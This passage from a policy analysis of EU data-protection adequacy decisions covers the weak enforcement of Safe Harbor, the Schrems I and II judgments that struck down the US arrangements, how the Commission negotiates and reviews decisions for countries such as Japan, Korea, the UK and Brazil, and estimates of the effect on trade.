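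Because checking was weak, Europeans also had to do some of it themselves. In 2010 German data protection authorities told exporters to verify at least that an American recipient's certification was still valid. Each such instruction made the adequacy decision less useful to exporters. The German authorities could also have suspended transfers to a company that was probably violating the principles, but by 2013 the Commission knew of no national authority that had ever done so. European companies also complained that a rival which joined Safe Harbor and ignored its rules had an unfair advantage over them.

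The argument for Safe Harbor is that the realistic alternative was weaker. The United States had no general privacy statute, so without a company's public commitment the FTC would often have had nothing to enforce on a European's behalf. Joining created duties that an American agency could enforce and that continued after the company left. The European Commission made a similar argument in 2004, when it welcomed the growth in membership because it was not sure that the same data would otherwise have had adequate protection. The FTC added in 2013 that a company promising Safe Harbor protections in its policy could probably not escape enforcement just because it had failed to register.

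The reply rebuts the claim that self-certification was worthless. The orders against Google and Facebook legally constrained companies with hundreds of millions of European users, and they grew out of voluntary promises. But the reply doesn't answer the criticism about checking. A duty influences a company that expects someone to notice a violation, and all but the largest Safe Harbor members probably thought that unlikely. The reply is weakest for companies that published a vague policy or none, because they had given the FTC little or nothing to enforce.

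The first review of the Data Privacy Framework suggests that the screening of applicants has improved more than the supervision of certified companies. The Commerce Department rejected 33 applications in the first year and worked with others to correct their policies. To monitor certified companies, it relied mainly on occasional searches of the web and social media. It found no violations and referred no company to the FTC. The European Commission accepted that the department had needed the year to set up the system, but asked for more spot checks and compliance questionnaires, and for FTC sweeps of particular sectors or requirements. The Commission had recommended routine investigations of Safe Harbor members eleven years earlier.

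## 2013 to 2020: the EU's top court strikes down two decisions on the United States

American companies' promises under Safe Harbor did not limit what the US government could do with European data. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much data the agency was collecting, including communications it obtained from internet companies under a programme called PRISM. By November the Commission had noticed that every company involved in PRISM appeared to be certified under Safe Harbor, which made the scheme one of the routes by which American intelligence agencies reached Europeans' data. The Commission concluded that Safe Harbor could not continue as it was, but that revoking it would hurt the companies that used it. It left the decision in force and opened talks with the US government.

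### One complaint about Facebook

Max Schrems, an Austrian who had used Facebook since 2008, complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner on 25 June 2013. Facebook's European users contracted with an Irish subsidiary, which sent some or all of their data to its American parent. Schrems asked the Commissioner to prohibit these transfers, arguing that American law and practice did not protect the data against surveillance. *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union judgment that lawyers call Schrems I, sets out these facts.

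The Commissioner declined to investigate. He saw no evidence that the NSA had looked at Schrems's own data, and he thought he was bound by the Commission's finding on Safe Harbor. Schrems challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court.

The High Court accepted that American surveillance served necessary aims but found that Snowden had exposed a "significant over-reach". It also found that Europeans had no effective right to be heard, because oversight of the agencies took place in secret and without the other side present. Under Irish law alone, the Commissioner would have had to investigate, but EU law governed the case, and no national court can annul a Commission decision. In July 2014 the High Court therefore paused the case and asked the Court of Justice whether an adequacy decision absolutely bound a national authority.

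Under this procedure, called a "preliminary reference", a dispute between one person and one regulator can lead the Court to strike down a decision that applies across the EU. Schrems had not formally asked anyone to annul Safe Harbor, but the Court examined its validity anyway to give the Irish judges a full answer.

### Schrems I

The Court first held that a national authority, though bound by an adequacy decision, must still examine a complaint about the approved country's law, independently and "with all due diligence". If the authority rejects the complaint, the complainant can go to a national court. If it finds the complaint convincing, it must be able to go to court itself. A national court that also doubts the decision's validity must refer the matter to the Court of Justice, which can overturn the decision. National authorities cannot overturn it themselves, but they must start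 this process when they find a complaint convincing.

The Safe Harbor decision also let authorities suspend transfers only to particular companies, and only under strict conditions. The Court held that the Commission had no power to restrict independent authorities in this way, which was a separate reason for annulling the decision.

The Court then held that "adequate" means that a foreign country's law or international commitments in fact ensure a level of protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, a definition that still applies. The EU's data protection legislation, read together with the Charter of Fundamental Rights (the EU's bill of rights), sets the EU level. The Court reasoned that a lower standard would let exporters avoid EU law by having the data processed abroad, the long-standing concern behind the transfer rules.

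Much of this was already in WP 12, the authorities' 1998 guidance, but that was only advice. The Court tied the standard to fundamental rights and said it would review the Commission's findings strictly, because the right was important and a bad decision could affect many people. The Commission must also check that a finding is still justified, both periodically and whenever evidence raises a doubt. Judges reviewing a decision take account of what has happened since the Commission adopted it, so a decision that was sound when adopted can become invalid later.

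The Court was more tolerant of self-certification than many of Safe Harbor's critics were. It did not object in principle to companies certifying themselves, but it said such a system is reliable only if effective "detection and supervision mechanisms" identify violations and lead to punishment in practice. Safe Harbor might well have failed this requirement, since the Commission had reported in 2013 that a significant number of certified companies did not fully comply, but the Court did not decide the point.

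The main concern of the Court of Justice of the European Union was government access to data. The Safe Harbor principles bound companies but not American authorities, and they did not apply where national security, the public interest or law enforcement required otherwise. The Chicago hotel chain could have kept every promise to its guest in Seville and still had to hand over her booking if American law demanded it. She would have had nowhere to complain, because the FTC and the private complaint bodies dealt only with the conduct of companies. The Court noted that the Commission's decision did not find that American law limited such access or gave people effective legal protection.

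The Court held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the "essence" of the right to private life in Article 7 of the Charter. It also held that a law giving people no legal means to see, correct or erase their data fails to respect the essence of the right to a remedy in Article 47. A government can defend an ordinary limit on a Charter right by showing that it is necessary and proportionate, but it cannot defend a limit that takes away the essence of the right.

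In Schrems I, the EU's top court held that the Commission's decision was invalid because it never stated that the United States in fact ensures adequate protection through its law or commitments. That omission was enough for annulment, a narrower ground than the judgment's reputation as a condemnation of American mass surveillance suggests. The Court cited the Commission's own admission that American authorities could use European data beyond what was strictly necessary, but it did not analyse any American statute. Lynskey, Murphy and Nolan (2025) describe the grounds as technical in *Digital Empire or Digital Fiefdoms?*, a study of the Commission's adequacy decisions.

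### What Privacy Shield changed

The Commission now had to make the findings it had left out. In its Privacy Shield decision of July 2016, it reviewed American rules on government access to data over 69 numbered paragraphs and concluded that any interference with Europeans' rights would be limited to what was strictly necessary.

The limits came mostly from Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), which President Obama had already issued in January 2014. It placed some restrictions on the interception of communications and extended them to foreigners. It also required the agencies to make their activities "as tailored as feasible". The Commission acknowledged that the directive did not use the legal terms "necessity" and "proportionality", but thought that it captured their essence.

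The new element was an ombudsperson. The Commission had conceded that American courts did not protect Europeans enough. Some surveillance powers could not be challenged in court at all, and judges dismissed claims by people who could not show "standing", meaning that the surveillance had affected them personally. In a letter of 7 July 2016, Secretary of State John Kerry therefore promised that a senior State Department official would serve as ombudsperson and handle Europeans' requests about surveillance. The ombudsperson would rely on existing American oversight bodies. If one of them found a violation, the agency responsible would have to correct it, and the ombudsperson could then tell the person who made the request that any violation had been remedied.

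### The second case

Schrems's complaint, meanwhile, had gone back to the Irish authority, which now investigated it and learned that Facebook was sending most of the data under standard contractual clauses, not Safe Harbor. Schrems therefore revised his complaint in December 2015. In May 2016 the authority provisionally concluded that he was right, because Europeans had no adequate remedy in the United States and a contract between two companies could not supply one. It then followed the procedure laid down in Schrems I and sued in the High Court to obtain another reference to the Court of Justice.

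The Data Protection Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Litigation concerning Standard Contractual Clauses ('SCCs')* describes a 21-day hearing in early 2017, in which the US government took part and five expert witnesses gave evidence on American law. The judge issued a 152-page judgment and in 2018 sent eleven questions to the Court of Justice. Facebook appealed, arguing with the US government's support that she had misunderstood American law. Ireland's Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in May 2019, having identified no finding of fact that the evidence could not support. The Court of Justice therefore relied largely on the Irish judge's findings and the European Commission's own decision for its understanding of American surveillance.

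The questions mainly concerned contracts, and it was not obvious that the Court would rule on Privacy Shield. Its Advocate General, an adviser who gives a non-binding opinion before judgment, thought a ruling would be premature, but he still wrote about forty pages on Privacy Shield and doubted that it was lawful. The Court did rule on it, because the Commission's finding on the United States bound the Irish authority until the Court annulled it, and so the finding's validity affected what the authority could do about Schrems's complaint.

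### Schrems II

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020), known as Schrems II, on 16 July 2020, seven years after the original complaint. The Court first had to decide whether EU law applied to transfers of data that American intelligence agencies might read. The EU treaty leaves national security to each member state, but the Court held that this rule concerns only member states. A transfer between two companies for commercial purposes falls under the GDPR, even if a foreign agency may later read the data. The GDPR also expressly requires the Commission to consider a foreign country's national security law.

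The Court next took up the Irish judge's question of whether to compare American law with EU law or with the national laws of the member states, including their practices on national security. It chose the GDPR, read in the light of the Charter. It declined to use national law, or to use the European Convention on Human Rights as a separate standard. (The Convention is an older treaty that binds all the member states but that the EU has not joined.) Much of the later criticism stems from this choice of standard.

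Under the Charter, a law that allows the state to interfere with privacy must be proportionate. The law itself must define the limits of the interference, set clear and precise rules with minimum safeguards against abuse, and permit only what is strictly necessary. The Court assessed two American legal bases for surveillance against these requirements.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act authorizes surveillance of foreigners outside the United States to obtain foreign intelligence. Under the PRISM programme, internet companies had to give the NSA all communications to and from a "selector", such as an email address. Under UPSTREAM, the operators of the internet's main cables and switches had to let the agency copy and filter the traffic. A special court approved both programmes once a year but did not check whether the agency had properly chosen its individual targets.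 The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Section 702 contained no limits on the power it conferred and no guarantees for the foreigners it might affect.

According to the Irish findings, Executive Order 12333 allowed the NSA to tap cables on the floor of the Atlantic and collect data before it reached the United States. No statute governed this activity and no court reviewed it. PPD-28 applied, but it permitted "bulk" collection where the agencies could not use an identifier for a specific target. The Court held that this did not define the scope of collection clearly enough, and that neither legal basis limited surveillance to what was strictly necessary.

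The Court also found the remedies inadequate. In reply to a question from the Court, the US government had admitted that PPD-28 gave people no rights they could enforce in court against the American authorities. The executive order gave them none either, so everything depended on the ombudsperson. The Court found that the ombudsperson was appointed by, and reported to, the Secretary of State. Nothing in the Commission's decision protected the official from dismissal or showed that the official could bind the intelligence agencies. The promise that the agencies would correct violations was a political commitment that Europeans could not enforce.

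### The reasoning as a test

The two judgments together amount to a test with four premises. An adequacy decision is valid only if all of them are true:

1. **Finding.** The Commission has found, and given reasons for finding, that the country's law or international commitments in fact ensure essentially equivalent protection.
2. **Supervision.** Authorities detect and punish violations of the data protection rules in practice.
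3. **Limits.** Clear and precise rules confine government access to what is strictly necessary.
4. **Redress.** People can take a case to an independent and impartial body whose rulings bind the government.

| Premise | Safe Harbor (2015) | Privacy Shield (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Failed, because the Commission never made it | Made, but the Court rejected it on limits and redress |
| Supervision | The Court stated the requirement without applying it | Not examined |
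| Limits | No finding in the decision; the Court did not analyse American statutes | Failed for Section 702 and Executive Order 12333 |
| Redress | No finding in the decision | Failed, because people had no enforceable rights and the ombudsperson lacked independence and binding power |

Meeting one premise does not make up for failing another. WP 12 perhaps allowed an assessor to offset a weakness elsewhere with good commercial privacy rules, but under the Court's test, a country with exemplary rules for companies still fails if its intelligence agencies are not accountable to anyone. The Court held that the gap in remedies for surveillance under the executive order was enough to make it "impossible" to find protection equivalent to Article 47.

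Neither annulment depended on how the companies had behaved, although researchers and officials had spent more than a decade documenting missing privacy policies and false claims of membership. Even if the American government had fixed every fault in self-certification after 2015, the court would still have struck down the second decision in 2020.

### The double-standard objection

American critics were angry about Schrems II, most of all about the comparison with Europe's own spies. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, called the ruling a "gobsmacking mix of judicial imperialism and Eurocentric hypocrisy", as Lynskey and colleagues report. He proposed trade penalties in response, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre. The same commentary quotes Peter Swire, a law professor who had been one of Facebook's expert witnesses in Dublin and who found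 it puzzling that citizens of one country should have a right to review the intelligence files of another.

The anger rests on a serious argument. EU law leaves national security to the member states, so the Court cannot fully review their intelligence services. But it can review a foreign country's services, because an adequacy assessment covers that country's security law. The United States therefore has to meet a standard that France or Germany may never have to meet. The European Law Blog's *Schrems II and Surveillance* calls the judgment remarkable for this reason.

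In *Squaring the Circle?*, Theodore Christakis (2021), a law professor in Grenoble, tested the objection on the French law of November 2015 on surveillance of international communications. The law allows bulk automated surveillance for purposes as broad as the "major interests of French foreign policy". No court or independent body has to approve a measure beforehand. A national commission learns of measures the government has taken, but it cannot tell people whether they were under surveillance or stop an operation. It can make a recommendation to the prime minister and, if the prime minister does nothing, go to France's highest administrative court. As far as Christakis knew in 2021, it had never gone to the court over international surveillance.

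The French commission can only make recommendations, so it looks much like the ombudsperson that the Court rejected, although it can go to a judge. France is probably not an isolated case. In a study for the European Parliament, quoted by SecurityWeek, Douwe Korff and Ian Brown concluded that the surveillance laws and practices of many member states "would clearly fail" the tests of Schrems II.

One reply is that the Court has since limited member states' surveillance too. In October 2020, less than three months after Schrems II, it ruled on British, French and other surveillance laws in two linked judgments, Privacy International and La Quadrature du Net. As Christakis and Propp (2021) explain in *How Europe’s Intelligence Services Aim to Avoid the EU’s Highest Court*, the Court held that EU law applies when a government orders telecommunications companies to collect, keep or hand over data,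 even for national security, but not when an intelligence service collects the data itself.

This reply answers part of the objection. PRISM and UPSTREAM worked by compelling companies, and a member state that did the same would now have to satisfy the Court as well. Tapping a seabed cable without a company's help is direct collection, which the Court reviews when the United States does it but not when a member state does. The double standard is therefore much clearer for Executive Order 12333 than for Section 702. Even where EU law does apply, the Court allows member states to order general retention of communications data for a limited time when they face a serious threat to national security.

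Several governments resisted even these limits. In February 2021 the Council adopted a French-backed draft of a new electronic privacy law that would have exempted all data processing for national security, whoever carried it out. France also asked its highest administrative court to disregard the October ruling. The court did not openly defy the ruling, but it reserved the power to put French security concerns ahead of EU standards. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* (2025) still describes the reach of EU law in this area as unclear.

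Defenders of the Court also point to the European Convention on Human Rights. It binds every member state and covers intelligence services, and people can enforce it at a separate court in Strasbourg. The Advocate General in Schrems II had suggested using the Convention as the standard wherever EU law does not reach the member states. That would have held the United States and the member states to the same standard for direct collection. But the Court of Justice did not follow him, which makes it hard to cite the Convention as proof of equal treatment.

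The Strasbourg court has also been more lenient. It gives governments wide discretion on national security, and its Grand Chamber accepted that the Convention does not forbid bulk interception as such, according to *Big Brother Watch and Others v the United Kingdom*, a commentary on the case of that name. Christakis adds that cases take years and that some governments are slow to comply. In January 2021, Hungary was still examining what changes it needed to make in response to a surveillance judgment that had become final about five years earlier. The court does still impose requirements, and its judges have repeatedly stressed the importance of independent authorization before surveillance begins.

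The simplest reply is that the treaties treat members and non-members differently, and the Court has to apply them. A second is that weak oversight in France is a reason to improve it there, and does not protect an Austrian whose messages are stored in California. Christakis acknowledges that the EU could accept the double standard and use adequacy to press for changes abroad that it cannot order at home, but he doubts that this is wise between allies.

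These replies successfully defend the judgment. The GDPR requires the Commission to examine foreign security law, and the Court could hardly have ignored that requirement just because the treaty stops it from examining French security law in the same way. But the replies do not remove the unfairness, because "essentially equivalent" means equivalent to the protection set out in EU law. Where intelligence services are concerned, this can be more protection than Europeans get from their own governments. The French statute is much better evidence for Peter Ford's 2002 complaint about European double standards than his own anecdote was.

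A related complaint concerns countries that never asked for an adequacy decision. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, observes that individual companies decide whether to send European data to Russia or China. The Court examined American law twice because the Commission had twice approved transfers to the United States. If a country has no adequacy decision, the Court has no such approval to review, however intrusive that country's agencies are.

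### The Commission and the Court read adequacy differently

The Court struck down both of the Commission's decisions approving the United States. The second judgment is harder than the first to reconcile with the idea that the two institutions wanted the same thing. Frans Timmermans, a vice-president of the Commission, welcomed the first, Schrems I, as confirming the approach the Commission was already taking in its talks with Washington. By the time of its second decision, the Commission had the Court's definition of adequacy. It examined American surveillance law at length and found the limits sufficient and the remedies effective, but the Court rejected both conclusions.

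Lynskey and colleagues argue that this disagreement is lasting. They analysed fifteen adequacy decisions and data protection authorities' opinions on them, and concluded that the Commission applies a laxer standard of adequacy than the Court. In one of their examples, the case law stresses that an independent body should approve surveillance before it starts. The EDPB has repeatedly raised concerns about American bulk collection without such approval, but the Commission has continued to treat American protection as adequate.

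Another example concerns what counts as a transfer. Some foreign companies are directly subject to the GDPR because they serve customers in Europe. The Commission apparently thinks an exporter can send data to such a company without an adequacy decision or contract clauses. The EDPB disagrees, and in *Bindl v Commission* the General Court repeated the EDPB's definition of a transfer, which makes no exception for these companies. Lynskey and colleagues think the reasoning of *Schrems II* also supports the EDPB's view, because European authorities have great difficulty enforcing the GDPR abroad, even where it formally applies.

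These examples are weaker evidence than the two annulments because the EDPB's opinions are not binding and *Bindl* comes from the lower of the two EU courts. But the general claim is persuasive, and the two institutions' different roles probably explain much of the gap. The Commission negotiates with an important trading partner and hears from the companies that would suffer if talks failed. In 2013 it wrote that Safe Harbor was defective and that revoking it would be costly, and it did not revoke it. The Court, by contrast, was applying the Charter to one person's complaint.

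### What happened to the companies

The first annulment caught many companies unprepared. Julie Brill, then an FTC commissioner, called the judgment an "enormous shock". Many exporters switched to standard contractual clauses while the Commission negotiated a replacement.

Privacy Shield had thousands of European and American users by 2020, according to the Atlantic Council's *Return of the transatlantic privacy war*. The Court gave them no transition period. It considered keeping the decision's effects in place for a time, as it sometimes does to avoid a legal vacuum, but found no vacuum because the GDPR's exceptions for particular situations still applied. Those exceptions were of little use to a company that moved payroll or customer records across the Atlantic every day.

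Standard contractual clauses remained valid, but the Court attached conditions that made them harder to use for transfers to the United States. Brookings' *The Court of Justice of the European Union in Schrems II* points out that the new risk extended well beyond large technology companies, to manufacturers and service businesses that depend on data. According to Stanford CIS, some European authorities were already suggesting that companies keep data in Europe.

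Facebook, later renamed Meta, kept transferring data for almost three years after the judgment. In May 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta's Irish subsidiary €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend transfers to the United States within five months. Meta said it would appeal and would rely on the next adequacy decision, which the Commission adopted that July, before the deadline.

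## From 2018: how adequacy decisions are negotiated, adopted and reviewed

Every adequacy decision that the Court annulled concerned the United States. For other countries, the Commission's judgement has in practice been final, so a lot depends on how it chooses, negotiates with and re-examines those countries. Since May 2018 it has followed Article 45 of the GDPR, which replaced Article 25 of the 1995 directive.

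### From first talks to adoption

Under Article 45 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), the Commission must consider government access to data, redress, independent supervision and international commitments. The Commission must also consider the rule of law and human rights in the country, how the country applies its legislation, and its limits on onward transfers.

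The article doesn't rank these factors. It also gives no country a right to an assessment and sets no deadline for one, so the Commission decides which countries to talk to. In January 2017 it published four considerations that guide the choice: the EU's commercial relations with the country, the volume of personal data flowing there, whether the country could be a model for its region, and the overall political relationship.

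During the talks, officials study the foreign law, question the government about it and look for ways to close the gaps. The talks are confidential, so outsiders mostly learn about progress from press statements. Kenya's talks, for example, began in 2024. On 16 November 2026, Kenya and the EU announced that they had finished the technical negotiations, but both still had to complete their formal procedures, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026). Kenya would be the first African country with such an arrangement.

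If the talks succeed, the Commission publishes a draft decision and sends it to the EDPB for a non-binding opinion. A committee of member states' representatives then votes on the draft. This is the only stage at which another body can block it. If a qualified majority votes against the draft (at least 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population), the Commission cannot adopt it as it stands. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission can usually adopt it unless more than half of the member states oppose it.

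The European Parliament cannot veto an adequacy decision. In May 2021 it urged the Commission to address several objections to British law, including one to bulk surveillance, before approving the UK. The Commission approved the UK the following month.

European Interest's *The EU and Brazil agree to create the biggest area* lists the jurisdictions the Commission had recognized before Brazil. The table adds Brazil and gives the approximate time between the European regulators' opinion and the Commission's decision.

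| Recognized jurisdiction | Decision | Months after the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | July 2000 | 14 |
| Canada (commercial organisations) | December 2001 | 11 |
| Argentina | June 2003 | 9 |
| Guernsey | November 2003 | 5 |
| Isle of Man | April 2004 | 5 |
| Jersey | May 2008 | 7 |
| Faroe Islands | March 2010 | 29 |
| Andorra | October 2010 | 11 |
| Israel | January 2011 | 14 |
| Uruguay | August 2012 | 22 |
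| New Zealand | December 2012 | 20 |
| Japan (mainly businesses) | January 2019 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | June 2021 | 2 |
| South Korea | December 2021 | 3 |
| United States (certified companies) | July 2023 | 4 |
| European Patent Organisation | July 2025 | 2 |
| Brazil | January 2026 | 3 |

The last stage has become much faster under the GDPR, but these figures exclude the negotiations, which take most of the time. The Commission named Japan and South Korea as priorities in January 2017 and adopted its decision on Japan two years later and on South Korea almost five years later.

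### What the two sides conceded

Japan already had an independent regulator when the talks began, so the two sides negotiated over particular gaps. Besides the Supplementary Rules for European data, Japan gave the Commission written assurances about police and intelligence access. It also set up a procedure for Europeans to ask the Japanese regulator to investigate such access.

The adequacy talks with Japan ended on 17 July 2018, the day the two sides signed their trade agreement, which took effect nine days after the adequacy decision. The Commission maintains that it does not bargain over data protection in trade talks, and the decision and the agreement are legally separate. The timing suggests that the politicians nonetheless saw them as parts of one relationship.

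South Korea had a larger problem, because it divided supervision among several bodies and its Personal Information Protection Commission lacked the independence and enforcement powers that the EU expected. In January 2020 the Korean parliament passed a reform that gave the regulator both from August. The two sides concluded their talks in March 2021. The regulator also issued a binding notice on how Korean law applies to European data, for example when a company passes it on to another country. The European Commission excluded from the decision credit information held by companies that Korea's financial regulator supervises.

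The United Kingdom had almost nothing to concede in 2021, because it had kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU. The Commission worried that the UK Parliament might change that law later, so it gave its adequacy decision an expiry date, 27 June 2025, which it had never done for another country. It also excluded data transferred for immigration control, where British law allowed the government to restrict people's rights over their data.

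An ordinary adequacy decision stays in force until someone acts against it, but the British one had an expiry date, or sunset clause, and would have lapsed if the Commission had done nothing. As that date approached, the UK Parliament was still considering a data bill that ministers had introduced in October 2024. The Commission proposed a six-month extension so that it could assess "a stable legal framework", EUbusiness reported. It adopted the extension on 24 June 2025, three days before the decision would have expired.

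The Data (Use and Access) Act became law that month. It gave companies more freedom to make automated decisions about people. It also let ministers approve data exports to countries whose protection is "not materially lower" than the UK's, which sounds weaker than essential equivalence. Civil society groups urged the Commission not to renew the decision, but the Commission renewed it on 19 December 2025, and it now runs until 27 December 2031.

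The sunset clause forced the Commission to re-examine a changing law by a fixed date. It is harder to establish whether the clause held back British reform. Ministers often said they wanted to keep adequacy, and they may have dropped ideas that would have put it at risk, but the renewal is not known to have required any change to the act.

The Commission took less than five months to adopt Brazil's adequacy decision, opening the formal procedure on 5 September 2025 and finishing it on 26 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted implementing decision on adequate level of protection*. Kanstinger reports that the EDPB pointed to how closely Brazilian law followed the GDPR. Unlike Japan, Brazil apparently did not need separate rules for European data, because it had already passed that law in 2018. Duball, in *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*, describes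 the decision as part of a wider trade partnership between the EU and several Latin American countries.

### Reviews

Besides monitoring approved countries, the Commission must review each decision at least every four years. It has tended to be late. Its report on Japan appeared in April 2023, just over four years after the decision, and its report on South Korea in July 2026, about four years and seven months after that decision. The GDPR also called for a report by May 2020 covering the eleven decisions still in force from the 1995 directive, but the Commission did not publish its review of them until 15 January 2024.

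That review was the first time the Commission had assessed government access to data in Andorra, Argentina, Canada, the Faroe Islands, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Israel, Jersey, New Zealand, Switzerland and Uruguay. The original decisions on them predated the Court's judgments on American surveillance. For example, exporters had therefore been sending data to Israel for thirteen years before the Commission published any assessment of what Israeli intelligence agencies could do with it. The Commission concluded that all eleven still provided adequate protection, and many had strengthened their laws since the original decisions.

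The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, sent the Commission the board's comments that December. In the *EDPB letter to the European Commission on its review*, Talus (2024) found the published reasoning incomplete but did not question the conclusions. The country reports on Argentina, Canada, Israel and New Zealand did not cover safeguards for automated decisions. Those on Jersey, Israel and Uruguay did not describe legal grounds other than consent for using data. The letter lists five topics, including these two, that some country reports did not cover. Israel's report omitted all five, and Canada's omitted four.

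Israel may well have rules on some of the topics that the report on it omitted, and the Commission was supposed to concentrate on developments since the original decisions. But the report gave readers less information for checking the Commission's conclusion than the Swiss report, which covered all five topics.

The board also asked for more information on how intelligence agencies operate in each country and on companies that voluntarily hand data to the police. The Commission had analysed how states of emergency and other general exceptions affected privacy, but had not published the analysis. Talus asked it to be more open in future about how it assesses the rule of law.

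The EDPB had not given a formal opinion on the review, because the GDPR requires one only when the Commission repeals, amends or suspends a decision. Member states also have no vote when the Commission leaves a decision in place. This makes it much easier to keep a country on the list than to remove it, which requires the Commission to propose a new act and get it through the committee.

The EDPB comments anyway. Its *Statement 2/2026 on the first review* (2026), on South Korea, deals mainly with changes to Korean data protection law, according to a summary by the French authority, CNIL, in *Actualité du CEPD*. Earlier in 2026, the board also wrote to the Commission about developments in Israel and, twice, in the United States.

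### Has the Commission ever repealed a decision?

The Commission appears never to have repealed or suspended an adequacy decision on its own initiative because a country's protection had declined. Talus confirms that it took no such step against any of the eleven older jurisdictions in the 2024 review. The Commission's dated list of documents from January 2019 to July 2026 contains adoptions, extensions, renewals and reviews but no repeal or suspension. All the countries it had approved before 2019 are still on the list, apart from Hungary, which no longer needed a decision after it joined the EU in 2004. Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield ended because the Court annulled them.

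In 2016 the Commission amended its older adequacy decisions to remove the restrictions on national authorities that the Court had found unlawful in Schrems I. The amendments corrected the Commission's own mistake and had nothing to do with events in the countries concerned.

Repeal would not be retroactive, and exporters could still transfer data using contracts or the GDPR's other routes. The Commission would have to consult the country about remedying the problem. In an emergency, it can act first and put the measure to the member states afterwards.

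The record may be clean because approved countries have kept their standards up, or because they make changes when the Commission quietly warns them. Israel's history supports the second explanation. The Commission may also be unwilling to offend a partner or disrupt trade, and its handling of Safe Harbor after 2013 is strong evidence for this explanation.

### Did adequacy change foreign law?

Many countries that received adequacy decisions had recently reformed their laws, but the prospect of adequacy may not have caused the reforms. A government that already wants a strong privacy law is more likely both to pass one and to ask for recognition afterwards. Better evidence comes from rules that a country would have had little reason to adopt if it weren't seeking an adequacy decision.

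Japan's Supplementary Rules are the clearest case, since they apply only to data sent under the EU's decision. Israel is nearly as clear a case. Computer Weekly's *European Commission ignores calls to reassess Israel data adequacy* reports that in November 2022 Israel's Ministry of Justice opened a consultation on new duties designed specifically to retain adequacy, which the ministry called a matter of "broad economic significance". The duties included keeping information accurate and telling people how companies use their data. They applied at first to data from Europe, and Israel later extended them to data processed domestically. This suggests that concessions a country makes to the EU can end up protecting its own people too.

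The Korean reform had several motives. The EU's objections to a weak regulator probably helped bring about the change in supervision, but the same package of laws also served Korea's own industrial policy by allowing companies to use data without consent for statistics and research once they had removed identifying details. Brazil is weak evidence for the effect of adequacy. Its legislators drew heavily on the GDPR in 2018, but they may have done so because it was the most complete model available, with recognition as a later benefit.

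In *International regulatory cooperation and services trade*, Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2026) found significant regulatory spillovers in Argentina and Uruguay, including changes to institutions in the region. Recognition can therefore influence neighbours that have no decision of their own. In Britain, by contrast, adequacy could at most slow the country's departure from rules it already had.

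### Effects on trade

The main estimates of adequacy's economic effect use a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the costs of trading, such as distance. The "structural" version also accounts for the barriers each country faces with all its other partners. Researchers can then test whether countries with adequacy trade more than the model would otherwise predict.

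*Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the fourteen decisions it counts between 2000 and 2020. It found that adequacy raised digital trade between the EU and the approved countries by 7 to 9 per cent relative to non-digital trade. This comparison helps isolate the effect of adequacy, because a new port or a general economic boom would raise both kinds of trade, whereas the right to move personal data should mostly affect digital trade.

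They also looked for a "club effect", meaning extra digital trade among the approved countries, for instance between Israel and Argentina. They found one only when the United States was included. They also used synthetic controls for this, a method that combines several unapproved countries into an artificial comparison country and compares it with the approved one over time. The size of the effect varied between countries.

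The main estimate also depends on the United States. *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions* (Hoekman, Ferracane and van der Marel, 2023), an earlier version of the study, put the effect at 6 to 14 per cent, equivalent to a cut in trade costs of up to 9 per cent, and attributed most of it to the American decisions. A government in a small economy should therefore not assume that recognition would bring it the average gain.

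The study of Argentina and Uruguay found larger effects. Adequacy increased Argentina's exports of digitally deliverable services, such as software or accounting, to other approved countries by around 28 per cent, and Uruguay's by 11 per cent. The effect could take five years or more to develop fully. These percentages measure exports to a different group of countries, so they don't contradict the estimate of 7 to 9 per cent.

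All these results may overstate the effect of adequacy. The Commission has stated that it considers commercial ties and data flows when it chooses whom to assess, so countries with promising digital trade are more likely to get a decision. A gravity model can correct for many fixed differences between countries, and the 2023 version also controlled for trade agreements with digital provisions. It is harder to correct for a government that improves its privacy law, its broadband and its support for exporters at the same time. The true effect is probably still positive, since adequacy removes a cost.

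In 2020 the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, and University College London's European Institute estimated that losing adequacy would cost British companies £1 billion to £1.6 billion. They interviewed lawyers, data protection officers and business representatives, estimated what a company of each size would spend on measures such as standard contractual clauses, and multiplied this by the number of companies likely to be affected. The total depends heavily on that number, which is hard to estimate because a small company may not know that it receives European data, or may ignore the requirement. The total leaves out wider effects such as lost trade and investment. The British government's later estimate was lower, with annual export losses in the hundreds of millions of pounds and one-off contract costs of roughly the same size.

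### Political selection and the dispute over Israel

Critics have long suspected that the Commission favours some countries for political reasons. ITIF's *Unlocking EU Global Digital Trade* (2023), a commentary from an American technology policy think tank, says that very little is known about how the EU prioritizes or assesses countries. It cites the United Kingdom, whose standards the EU began to doubt as soon as the country left the bloc.

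The British example is weaker than it looks because, although the text of the law hardly changed at Brexit, the UK left the jurisdiction of the Court and the Commission, which had been able to make it comply. Its intelligence agencies also became subject to an adequacy assessment, which cannot happen to a member state's agencies. ITIF's complaint about secrecy is more convincing, although in 2017 the Commission did publish its four considerations for choosing countries. One of them is the political relationship with the country, which partly confirms the suspicion that politics influences the choice.

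Using politics to decide which countries to assess first is defensible, because the Commission has limited staff and an assessment takes years. Letting politics also decide which countries pass or stay on the list would be much more serious, and critics accuse the Commission of doing this with Israel.

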